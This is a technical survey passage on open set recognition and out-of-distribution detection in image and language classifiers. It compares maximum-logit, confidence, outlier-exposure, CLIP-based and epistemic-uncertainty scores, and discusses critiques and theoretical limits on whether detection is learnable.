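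In a larger experiment, Vaze and colleagues tested existing ImageNet classifiers of several designs on two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one close in meaning to the known classes ("hard") and one more distant ("easy"). The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 on the hard set and 0.63 on the easy one. Accuracy therefore accounts for about 77% (0.88 squared) of the variation in AUROC on the hard set and 40% on the easy set. Within the ResNet family, whose members differ mainly in depth, the correlations were 0.99 and 1.00, but they come from only a few networks.

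A vision transformer, a network of a different design, did not fit the trend. Its result is hard to interpret because, before its final training on ImageNet's thousand classes, it had learned from a larger collection that included the supposedly unknown classes. The trend on the small datasets was also less clear at very high accuracy. Vaze and colleagues suggest that AUROC may be too close to its maximum there to show a pattern, or that the link may weaken.

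### Ordinary classifiers against specialised methods

If accuracy matters this much, a comparison of methods is fair only when the networks are equally well trained. Researchers had often copied the baseline's results from a study that trained its networks for just 30 epochs. On Tiny ImageNet, the published AUROC for confidence was 0.577, and training for 100 epochs alone raised it to 0.689. The table shows the results with the full set of training improvements. The ARPL columns are for the version that also trains on generated stand-ins for unknown inputs.

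| Dataset | Confidence, published | Confidence, better training | Maximum logit, better training | ARPL, published | ARPL, better training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.997 | 0.992 |
| House numbers | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.967 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.910 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, with 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 0.981 |
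| CIFAR-10, with 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.951 | 0.967 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.782 | 0.825 |

Better training raised the average AUROC of confidence by 0.139, and switching to the maximum logit added another 0.017, so nearly 90% of the improvement came from training. When ARPL also received the better training, its average AUROC differed from that of the maximum logit by less than 0.001.

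Other specialised methods did no better overall. OpenMax limits open space, but its published AUROCs were 0.695 on CIFAR-10 and 0.576 on Tiny ImageNet, close to those of the poorly trained confidence baseline. OSRCI, which generates artificial unknown images and trains on them, reached only 0.626 on Tiny ImageNet even with better training. OpenHybrid, which fits a density model to the network's features, has a published AUROC of 0.950 on CIFAR-10, higher than the maximum logit's. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce its results, probably because the original training was far longer than theirs.

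The maximum logit also performed about as well as ARPL on harder datasets. With bird species as the classes, its AUROC was 0.88 on easy unknown species and 0.79 on hard ones, compared with 0.84 and 0.76 for ARPL. ARPL did slightly better on ImageNet.

Training still affects such comparisons. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that arrange the features so that each known class forms a compact cluster. With confidence as the score, one of these methods, SpHOR, had an AUROC of 0.81 on easy unknown birds and 0.72 on hard ones. The paper's ordinary classifier had 0.73 and 0.68, so shaping the features helped in that experiment. But both networks did worse than the ordinary classifier that Vaze and colleagues had trained five years earlier, which also labelled 86% of known birds correctly, compared with 77% for SpHOR. The older network started from different weights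 and trained for 600 epochs instead of 200, so these results don't show which method would do better under equal conditions.

Matching the specialised methods is also a modest standard. An AUROC of 0.79 on hard birds matches the example with ten inputs, where rejecting the owl meant rejecting four of the six garments. In *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2021) describes a classifier that identified freshwater insects to assess the health of streams. It was about 90% accurate on its 54 classes, but the United States has some 1,200 species. By a simple estimate from 2011, it wrongly rejected 20% of known insects and wrongly accepted 20% of new ones at the threshold where the two rates were equal. Dietterich considered the classifier unusable until someone solved this problem.

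### The calibration argument

Vaze and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the correlation, based on calibration. For a calibrated classifier, accuracy matches confidence at every level c:

P(predicted label = true label | confidence = c) = c

Their argument has four steps:

1. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones.
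2. With unlimited data, a classifier that minimised this loss would therefore be perfectly calibrated.
3. A classifier that makes fewer errors on test data is probably closer to that minimum, so it should be better calibrated.
4. If low confidence indicates a new class, a better calibrated classifier should be better at detecting new classes.

The last step does not follow from the others. The definition assumes that the true label is always one of the known classes, and its probability is an average over inputs from the known distribution. Two classifiers could give identical outputs for every garment while one gives every owl a confidence of 0.34 and the other gives every owl 0.99. They would be equally accurate and equally well calibrated, but only the first could detect owls.

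Adding owls to the definition would not help. Every label for an owl is wrong, so a calibrated classifier would need to give it a confidence of zero, and softmax over K classes cannot give a confidence below 1/K.

The argument also doesn't cover the maximum logit, the score that Vaze and colleagues recommend. Dividing every logit by two can considerably improve or worsen a classifier's calibration, but it keeps the maximum logits in the same order, so their AUROC for detecting unknown inputs doesn't change.

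Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unknown inputs matter. The calibration argument therefore can't give a guarantee from the known data alone. It needs a further assumption, for example that a network responds to new classes much as it does to difficult examples of known ones.

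A simpler explanation for part of the correlation is that better training raises the scores of known inputs. In the example with ten inputs, if training raised the two lowest garment confidences from 0.80 to 0.90 and from 0.60 to 0.85 but left the unknown inputs unchanged, AUROC would rise from 0.79 to 0.83 and FPR95 would fall from 50% to 25%. The classifier would have learned nothing about unknown inputs, but fewer known inputs would have similar confidences to them. The owl, with a confidence of 0.96, would still be accepted. The benefit would disappear if the training raised confidence on unknown inputs equally.

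### Why unfamiliar inputs produce small features

A better explanation of why these scores work starts with the length of the feature vector φ. Dhamija and colleagues had already noticed that unknown inputs tend to have short feature vectors, and Vaze and colleagues tracked how this difference develops during training. All images had feature vectors of about the same length at first, but those of known classes grew much longer than those of unknown classes as training went on.

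The training loss suggests why. For an image of class c, it is

L = −z_c + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), with z = Wφ

Suppose there are two classes and the logit of the correct class is higher by 2. The loss is 0.13. Doubling the length of φ doubles the gap to 4 and lowers the loss to 0.02, so training favours long features for images that the network classifies correctly. If the logit of the wrong class is higher by 2, the loss is 2.13. Doubling the length of φ raises the loss to 4.02 and halving the length lowers the loss to 1.31, so training favours short features for images that the network misclassifies.

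This calculation covers only known images, since the training data contain no others. Vaze and colleagues suggest that the network also gives short features to images of new classes, as it does to difficult known images. Their measurements support this for CIFAR-10, where the length of φ alone was a very good rejection score. The difference in length also explains why the maximum logit works better than confidence, since softmax removes much of the information about length.

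The advantage does not always hold, even in their own results. In the first Tiny ImageNet experiment, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than confidence, 0.696 against 0.689, but confidence did slightly better on a summary of the open-set classification rate curve, which also reflects whether the accepted known inputs get the right label.

### The familiarity hypothesis

A network might produce short features because it responds to something new in the image, or because it fails to detect the patterns it has learned. In 2022, Dietterich and Alex Guyer proposed that the second explanation is mostly right, and called this the familiarity hypothesis. Many features are high when a certain pattern, such as fur or a wheel, is present and near zero when it is absent. A new object shows fewer of the patterns that count in favour of any known class, so all the logits tend to be low.

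They trained a network on six classes of CIFAR-10 and counted how many features exceeded 1. Images from the known classes averaged about ten such features, and images from the other four classes averaged about six.

A second experiment tested whether the missing features belong to the object or to its background. The known classes were eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and the unknown ones were seven others, including cats, cars and sofas. The experiment had three steps:

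1. Blur the object in each known image, leave the background sharp, and record which features change. These features must depend on the object.
2. For each unknown image, compare what every feature adds to the logit with what it adds on average for images of the known class.
3. Add up the shortfall separately for different types of feature.

For the unknown image with the lowest maximum logit, the total shortfall was about 7.5. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of this, and features that rise when the object is missing and count against the class accounted for another 1.1. Across all 857 unknown images, the first group of features explained nearly all the variation in the score. This agrees with the hypothesis, but the blurring left the outlines of objects intact, so it could miss features that respond only to shape.

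If the hypothesis is right, rejection should fail in predictable ways. A known object that is partly hidden shows fewer familiar patterns, so the system may reject it as new. The system may miss a new object next to a familiar one, because the familiar object still produces a high logit. For instance, it could classify an owl sitting on a T-shirt as a T-shirt. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by adding familiar patterns to the background of an image.

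New classes that closely resemble known ones are also difficult, because they share most of the familiar patterns. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" and notes that classifiers tend to mistake such classes for known ones with high confidence.

Dietterich reports an experiment by Risheek Garrepalli that tested how much a better score could recover from the same features. Garrepalli compared the maximum logit with a random forest that had an unfair advantage, because it learned to separate known from unknown inputs using labelled examples of both. He also repeated the test with a network that had learned all the classes, including the ones that counted as unknown.

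| Method | AUROC, CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | AUROC, CIFAR-100 (80 known classes, 20 unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Detector trained on the same features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Detector trained on features of the network that learned all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

The features contained considerably more information about novelty than the maximum logit used. But a real system has no labelled examples of the classes it must reject, so it may be unable to use some of that information. Better training can also achieve a similar improvement. Vaze and colleagues' maximum logit scored 0.936 on CIFAR-10, higher than Garrepalli's detector using the ordinary network's features, though the networks and unknown classes differed.

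Unknown inputs can also become harder to tell from known ones as they pass through the network. Wang and colleagues recorded the largest activations at several depths of a network trained on CIFAR-10 classes. New classes from the same dataset looked like known ones in the early layers and differed only later. House numbers were clearly different in the early layers but more similar to the known images in the later layers, which produce the logits. This may explain why the CIFAR-100 classifier of Vaze and colleagues detected random noise less well (AUROC 0.74) than CIFAR-10 photographs (0.78), although noise looks nothing like a photograph.

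### Outlier exposure and the results at larger scale

Outlier exposure, like some other methods, trains a network to give all classes equal probability on negative examples, called outliers. These usually come from a large and varied collection of images.

On small datasets it was the best method that Wang and colleagues tested. With CIFAR-10 as the known data and 300,000 varied images as outliers, the average AUROC of confidence over six foreign datasets rose from 0.93 to 0.99. They then tried it on ImageNet and on detailed collections of birds, cars and aircraft, using either photographs of places or 15 million general photographs (YFCC15M) as outliers. These are some of the AUROCs for the maximum logit:

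| Images to detect | Ordinary training | Outliers: places | Outliers: YFCC15M |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ImageNet classes, easy | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| New ImageNet classes, hard | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| New bird species, easy | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| New bird species, hard | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Known ImageNet classes, corrupted photographs | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Known ImageNet classes, artistic versions | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

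Outlier exposure helped a little with new ImageNet classes when the outliers were photographs of places, and otherwise made detection worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how closely the outliers resemble the images to be detected. On the small benchmarks, the 300,000 training outliers happened to resemble the foreign test images. Suitable outliers are much harder to find for a thousand classes or for rare birds. Their measurements support this explanation, since detection got worse as the outliers got further from the test images.

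Scores that depend on feature length performed better, and Wang and colleagues recommend them. With ordinary training, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than confidence on corrupted photographs (0.68 against 0.65) and on artistic versions of known classes (0.87 against 0.81). But for new classes of ImageNet objects, birds, cars and aircraft, the two scores' AUROCs never differed by more than 0.002.

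The advantage of the maximum logit at this scale therefore came from covariate shift. A drawing of a known dog breed lacks many familiar textures, so it produces smaller logits. Flagging the drawing is useful if the classifier is likely to mislabel it, but open set recognition requires the system to accept it and name the breed.

Bahavan and colleagues compared the maximum logit with confidence across four training methods and three datasets. The maximum logit had the higher AUROC in all 12 comparisons on easy unknown classes, but confidence did better in 10 of the 12 on hard ones, usually by less than 0.01. We would expect something like this under the familiarity hypothesis, because hard unknown classes share more patterns with the known ones and so produce larger features.

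Wang and colleagues also report that more accurate classifiers were worse at OOD detection on large datasets. They state this in a single sentence and give no correlation, so it is weak evidence that the link between accuracy and OOD detection generally reverses there. Their small experiments contain clearer exceptions. Mixup, a training technique that blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.5% to 95.8% but lowered the maximum logit's average AUROC on foreign datasets from 0.94 to 0.87. On the open set recognition tests, AUROC stayed at about 0.90 to 0.91. Two ways of training ARPL gave accuracies of 93.0% and 91.0%, and the less accurate network had the higher AUROC on foreign datasets, 0.95 against 0.90.

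The link between accuracy and OOD detection thus seems to depend on how the classifiers differ. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the two across four ResNets of different sizes, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data. Using a larger network of the same family is a different kind of improvement from using a technique that blends images, and accuracy alone does not show which kind a developer has made.

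### Vision-language models

Models that learn from images together with text might seem to avoid the problem, since they do not train on a fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, can classify images for which nobody has trained it specially. This is known as zero-shot classification:

1. The user writes a list of class names and turns each into a phrase, such as "a photo of a boot".
2. One part of the model converts each phrase into a vector, and another part converts the image into a vector of the same length.
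3. The model computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase, and the most similar name becomes the label.

The similarities can play the role of logits. A score called maximum concept matching divides them by a temperature T, applies softmax and takes the largest probability:

maxₖ exp(sₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T)

Here sₖ is the similarity between the image and the name of class k, and a low score marks the image as unknown. The score is ordinary confidence computed over a list of names, so it too depends only on the differences between the similarities. Suppose a photograph of a T-shirt has similarities of 0.30, 0.24 and 0.20 with "T-shirt", "trousers" and "boot", and a photograph of an owl has 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10. The owl's similarities are all 0.10 lower, but the differences between them are the same, so both images get the same score at any temperature T (0.997 at T = 0.01).

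Miller and colleagues argued in 2024 that such models are still closed-set, because they choose from a finite list of names. A user can add "owl" to the list, but the next unknown object might be a lamp. Adding thousands of names would cover more objects, but it would also add more near-synonyms and similar classes, so the model might label a T-shirt a "jersey".

Class names supply information that training images alone may lack. Vaze and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on Labradors and British Shorthair cats. A poodle belongs to a new class if the classes are breeds, but not if they are dogs and cats, and the images don't show which was intended. The names "Labrador" and "British Shorthair" make the intention clearer to a person, but a zero-shot classifier given only these two names would still have to assign the poodle to one of them.

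Broad training could also give a model useful features for the classes that count as unknown. Garrepalli's detector did much better on CIFAR-10 when the network had learned all the classes. CLIP has probably learned from many pictures of owls, so its features may represent an owl well even when the user's list omits the name. A score that compares the image only with the listed names makes little use of this. When the model has already seen the unknown classes, as with the vision transformer, it also becomes unclear what a test measures.

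The experiments so far do not settle whether a better classifier is enough. Wang and colleagues found that methods that do well on open set recognition usually also do well on OOD detection. CLIP fitted this pattern when they trained only a new last layer on its fixed features, but not when they used it zero-shot or retrained the whole model. They also combined CLIP with outlier exposure on many datasets, using YFCC15M as the outliers, and found no consistent relation between detection performance and how similar the outliers were to the test images. They suggest this is likely because CLIP had already learned from these photographs, so treating them as outliers damaged its features.

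More recent results with CLIP also vary greatly by subject. In Wisell and Sekeh's tests, energy was nearly perfect on photographs of plants and animals but worse than chance on colorectal tissue. CLIP's training data probably contained far fewer pictures of tissue, which may explain some of the difference.

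## The argument that classifiers answer a different question

Vaze and colleagues expect better classifiers to be better at rejecting unknown inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that better classification can never be enough, because training on known classes rewards only the features that tell those classes apart. A classifier of cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains a pattern that separates the two. Boult and colleagues similarly wrote that "uncertain is not unknown". Li and colleagues extend the objection to feature distances, ensembles and generative models.

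### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Label uncertainty is uncertainty about which known label is right. OOD uncertainty is uncertainty about whether the input comes from the known distribution at all. A threshold on confidence treats the first as a measure of the second, which works in only two of these four cases:

| | Low label uncertainty | High label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Known input | Ordinary T-shirt: correctly accepted | Garment halfway between T-shirt and shirt: wrongly rejected |
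| Unknown input | Owl with a confident label: wrongly accepted | Owl with an even split: correctly rejected |

Li and colleagues apply this criticism to all scores based on logits, but it fits confidence and entropy best, because the maximum logit and energy also depend on the common level of the logits.

Li and colleagues showed the first error using the many ImageNet photographs that contain several objects, each with its own class. A picture of a desk with a keyboard and a mug has three defensible labels, so a good classifier should be unsure which one to give. They used human annotations to select such pictures and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs whose classes don't overlap with ImageNet's thousand. They tested five networks, the largest of which had learned from a huge collection of internet images. The AUROC for telling the two groups apart was only about 0.6.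 This subset is deliberately difficult, and the same scores did better on ImageNet as a whole, but the pictures in it are ordinary members of the known distribution.

The purest example of the second error came from pictures of striped surfaces, which belong to no ImageNet class. All the scores tested separated these from known images about as well as chance. In a smaller experiment, a network trained to distinguish cars from trucks labelled photographs of dogs as trucks, with almost the same distribution of confidence as for real trucks.

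The average FPR95 over 14 ImageNet classifiers and three sets of unknown images was 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for the maximum logit, entropy and energy. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so confidence did help distinguish unknown images from known ones. A confidence threshold that rejected 5% of the known images rejected about a third of the unknown ones.

They also tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96% accurate. With a cut-off that accepted 95% of Multi-NLI pairs, the four scores did no better than chance on SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, accepting between 95.0% and 95.7% of its pairs. For QNLI, which Li and colleagues describe as adapted from a question-answering dataset, they report an acceptance rate above 92% in the text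 but between 83% and 88% in the table.

SNLI is a questionable test of new classes because it uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so an open set system should accept its sentence pairs. QNLI is more relevant, since its labels indicate whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

### What the features could reveal

A system can miss an unknown input because the network's features don't distinguish it from known inputs, or because the score doesn't use the features that do. To separate these causes, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, then tested it on other images of both kinds. They call this detector an oracle because it was trained on examples of what it must reject. They count the oracle's error, one minus its AUROC, as irreducible.

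An accurate classifier's features can still fail to separate unknown inputs from known ones. One network distinguished airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs were almost the same as those for cats. A score based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs. Logits would not have helped much, because the last layer computes them from the same features.

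When separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still had an error of more than 5% (an AUROC slightly below 0.95) with the largest network, a version of DINOv2 trained on 142 million images. Its AUROC was well above that of any of the six practical scores in the comparison, so missing information doesn't explain most of those scores' failures. "Irreducible" is too strong a word for the rest, since a nonlinear detector might find differences that a linear one misses.

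Li and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to irrelevant features. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Limiting it to the combinations of features that worked best against one particular set of unknown images raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. But the useful combinations differed from one set to another. Using 32 combinations chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but considerably worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals.

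Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, used a similar approach, which produced the oracle results that Dietterich reports. Garrepalli's study also covers a hybrid network, trained both to classify an image and to reconstruct it from the same features. These are its AUROCs:

| Method | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 unknown) | CIFAR-100 (80 known classes, 20 unknown) |
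|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.787 | 0.724 |
| Oracle detector on the same features | 0.983 | 0.828 |
| Oracle detector on features of a network that learned all classes | 0.997 | 0.857 |

On CIFAR-10, learning to reconstruct images raised the oracle's AUROC from 0.905 to 0.983, but raised the maximum logit's AUROC only from 0.776 to 0.787. The extra training added much information about novelty to the features, but hardly any of it reached the logits. This supports the objection to prediction scores more directly than a low AUROC alone would.

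There is also a theoretical reason to expect poor features. Garrepalli notes that a classifier with k classes needs to keep only about log₂ k bits about an image, or less than three bits for six classes. The oracle's success on CIFAR-10 shows that networks keep much more than this. The oracle did worse with 80 known classes, perhaps because a new class is then more likely to share features with one of them.

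Garrepalli concludes that researchers should concentrate on better scores. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that finding them is harder than it appears from the table, because the best way to use the features depends on which unknown inputs arrive. An oracle measures what a detector could achieve with advance information about those inputs.

### Remedies that keep the same training goal

Combining two scores helps if they fail on different inputs, but both fail when known and unknown inputs have the same features. Li and colleagues put confidence and the Mahalanobis distance on the same scale and added them. The sum improved the detection of textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets of images. They also tested ViM, an established method that combines features and logits, and it was not consistently better than its components.

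Outlier exposure does change what the network learns, since it trains the network to be uncertain on negative examples. Applied to a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved the detection of most kinds of new images, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the negative examples used. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered pictures of known classes. This is a serious drawback for a system that should still recognise a T-shirt in a bad photograph. Wang and colleagues had already found that outlier exposure often fails to improve detection at larger scale.

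An extra output for "none of these", which seems the most direct answer to the objection, can fail on inputs unlike its training examples. Li and colleagues trained a network on two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and used pictures of cups and skyscrapers as examples of a third class, "unknown". The network recognised bottles and cans as unknown, because they resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. The extra output had learned what cups and skyscrapers look like, rather than learning to recognise everything outside the two known classes.

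Larger networks trained on more data did improve detection, and substantially. These are some of the FPR95 figures from Li and colleagues, where lower is better:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, confidence | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, confidence | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
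| DINOv2, largest version | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Li and colleagues stress that errors remain even in the last row. But the maximum logit missed 85% of the ImageNet-OOD images with the smallest network and 45% with the largest, a large improvement despite the mismatch in objectives. In a separate comparison of 54 networks, they found, much as Vaze and colleagues did, that more accurate classifiers generally had a higher AUROC for confidence. The relation was nearly linear up to an accuracy of about 75% and looser above it, where the pretraining data mattered more. Some of the best networks had already trained on the "unknown" classes, because their training data included the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD comes.

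### When epistemic uncertainty vanishes

Ensembles and dropout are meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, the part of the entropy decomposition that reflects disagreement between plausible models. Many researchers consider it the principled basis for detecting unknown inputs, because it should grow with distance from the training data. Li and colleagues object that it also shrinks as data from the known classes accumulate. With unlimited data from those classes, a model's parameters would be fully determined, and its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including inputs from unknown classes such as owls.

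In the earlier example of three networks, the gaps between their logits for T-shirt and boot on an unfamiliar picture were 14, 6 and −2, and their averaged confidence was 0.71. In a simple statistical model, uncertainty about the parameters falls with the square root of the number of examples, so a hundred times as many training garments would make the spread ten times smaller. The gaps would then be 6.8, 6 and 5.2, and the averaged confidence 0.997. A threshold of 0.8 would reject the picture before the garments were added and accept it afterwards, although the added garments contain no information about what the picture shows.

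Li and colleagues tested this by training a linear layer to separate airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network already trained on ImageNet. They approximated the distribution over plausible weights with a normal distribution. As they added training data, this distribution narrowed and detection worsened to nearly the level of a single network.

The argument works best for a linear layer, since enough known data determine its weights and therefore its output everywhere. Two flexible networks, however, can make the same predictions for every garment but different predictions for owls, and no amount of additional garment data will settle which is right. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) describes the first situation, in which committing to the true function removes epistemic uncertainty both on the known distribution and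 away from it, and contrasts it with neural networks, a much more powerful class of models. Its successor, *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021), nevertheless concludes that Bayesian uncertainty does not in general enable a network to detect unfamiliar inputs. Whether networks' predictions for an owl differ depends on which functions the design and prior assumptions favour, and researchers rarely choose these with unfamiliar inputs in mind.

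Epistemic uncertainty therefore need not vanish in deep networks, but experiments show that it can, and not only for the reason Li and colleagues give. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that it collapsed in large models and sometimes also when training data were scarce. In theory, both conditions should increase epistemic uncertainty, because the parameters are most uncertain when a large model is trained on little data. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that epistemic uncertainty commonly collapses as model capacity grows.

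*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that large models may behave like averages of many smaller ones, which could hide disagreement among the smaller ones. Suppose four networks are given an image of an owl, and two assign all probability to "T-shirt" while the other two assign it all to "boot". The disagreement among the four networks, a measure of epistemic uncertainty, is 0.69, and their average entropy is zero. If the networks are averaged in pairs, with one of each kind in each pair, both pairs predict an even split, so the disagreement between the pairs is zero and their average entropy is 0.69. In the paper's experiments, a CIFAR-10 ensemble scored by epistemic uncertainty got worse at detecting house numbers as the groups grew. In the owl example, however, the total entropy stays at 0.69, so a threshold on it would still reject the image.

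Epistemic uncertainty can still work well in particular cases. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) reports that, on data from a known formula, it was about as sensitive as a similarly complex GAN discriminator, a network that learns to tell real data from generated data. This is evidence that the score can be useful in a controlled setting, but it doesn't show how well the score works on photographs or much larger datasets.

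### What an exact answer would require

Comparing two densities gives the exact answer to whether an input is unknown. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) states that the best possible score is

s(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

where p_in is the density of known inputs and p_out that of unknown inputs. Only the threshold depends on how one weighs the two kinds of error. The paper takes up the argument of Li and colleagues that epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data while this ratio does not.

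A generative model estimates only the denominator of the ratio, the density of known inputs. Li and colleagues give an example in which known inputs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The ratio is exp(2x − 2), so the best score is x, which has an AUROC of 0.92. A model that has learned the known distribution perfectly ranks inputs by their distance from 0, so −3 and 3 get the same score, and its AUROC is 0.86. Shifting the model's mean far below 0 makes it a very poor description of the known data but raises its AUROC to 0.92.

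The same happened with real images. When Li and colleagues made a density model of ImageNet features fit the known data less well, it became steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. The Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, failed badly at detecting textures, and often reconstructed noisy texture images accurately although it had never trained on them.

One problem is that a density depends on irrelevant details. If the known data contain equally many dogs and cats, but a thousand breeds of dog and only ten of cat, a model of breeds makes a typical dog look a hundred times rarer than a typical cat. Someone who wants to detect animals other than dogs and cats would have to make the model ignore breeds.

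The example with two normal distributions also shows a difficulty with Li and colleagues' call for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution. If the unknown inputs had a mean of −2 instead of 2, the best score would be −x, and using x would give an AUROC of 0.08. The known data are identical in both cases, so no one can tell from them which score to use. If the two cases are equally likely, the best choice is distance from 0, which is what the perfect generative model uses. Estimating the probability therefore requires some assumption about the unknown inputs, and the methods that Li and colleagues criticise are ways of making one.

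Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, worked out when known data are enough to learn to detect unknown inputs. They consider a set of possible situations, each with its own distributions of known and unknown inputs. Detection is learnable for that set if a single algorithm, which sees only known examples, approaches the best available rule in every situation as the number of examples grows. They prove that no such guarantee can hold for every possible distribution, although guarantees of this kind can in ordinary classification.

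Overlap between known and unknown inputs is one obstacle. Suppose 20% of the known inputs and 50% of the unknown ones fall in a region where the two look alike, and everything else is easy to separate. If a share α of all inputs is unknown, accepting the inputs in that region gives an error rate of 0.5α, and rejecting them gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better only when α is below 2/7. An algorithm trained only on known data has no information about α, so whichever rule it chooses will be the worse choice for some values of α.

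Measuring AUROC instead of errors removes the dependence on α, but the problem remains. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, where different unknown distributions may require incompatible rankings. In a simple case, no single score can reach an AUROC of 0.92 for both the unknown inputs with mean 2 and those with mean −2.

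Learning to detect unknown inputs can be impossible even when they never overlap with known ones, because a finite training sample is compatible with many possible boundaries between the two. For rules based on fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues prove that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 256 to the power of 3,072 possible versions, so the result is of little practical use. The more useful positive result concerns far unknowns, whose classes and style clearly differ from those of the known images. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

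Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider this view too pessimistic. They relax the definition so that the number of examples needed may vary between situations without a common limit. Detection is then learnable if every unknown input is at least a fixed distance τ from all known ones. The algorithm can accept everything within τ of a training example, because no unknown input can be there, and as examples are added, the accepted area covers more of the known region. If the known region also has a limited diameter, one sample size suffices for all situations. They prove similar results for distributions whose density varies smoothly.

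Garov and Chaudhuri show that even under the relaxed definition, it is not enough that known and unknown inputs don't overlap, which disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues. They suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as a clear distance between known and unknown inputs. Their algorithms measure distance from the training examples and ignore the class labels, so they support methods that model the known region more than methods that threshold predictions.

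### What an inexact score can still do

A score can be useful without measuring exactly what one wants to know, just as a fever is a useful sign of infection although it has other causes. The practical question is how much a user loses by relying on it, which depends on what the system is for. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* notes that the best score changes when detection is combined with the classifier's own task. Suppose that a wrong label and an accepted unknown input each cost 1, that rejecting a known input costs 0.1, and that the confidences are the true probabilities for known inputs. Comparing the expected costs shows that the system should reject an input when

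(1 − confidence) + (π / (1 − π)) · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > 0.1

where π is the share of unknown inputs. The first term is label uncertainty and the second is OOD uncertainty. A garment with a confidence of 0.6 exceeds the limit on the first term alone, so rejecting it is correct here, although Li and colleagues would count it as an error of detection. An owl with a confidence of 0.99 contributes only 0.01 through the first term, and the system can reject it only if it has some estimate of the second. The formula thus softens the complaint about ambiguous known inputs and leaves the complaint about confident unknown ones intact.

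The importance of the first complaint also depends on which known inputs a system rejects. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, with energy as the score. The known inputs that overlapped with unknown ones were mainly those that the classifier misclassified with low confidence, while correctly classified inputs stayed relatively separate. Rejecting the overlapping inputs would therefore lose few correct answers. Rejecting the ImageNet pictures with several objects could lose more, since "desk" may be a good label for a picture that also shows a keyboard.

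Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, shows that some apparent failures come from the test. Balachandran measured how switching off parts of a network changed its internal representation of a document. With memos as the unknown class, the AUROC was 0.326, far worse than chance, because both the network and the detector had trained on memos, so the detector was right to treat them as familiar. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Balachandran calls this finding, a removable flaw in how one benchmark was built, complementary to Li and colleagues' criticism of the task itself.

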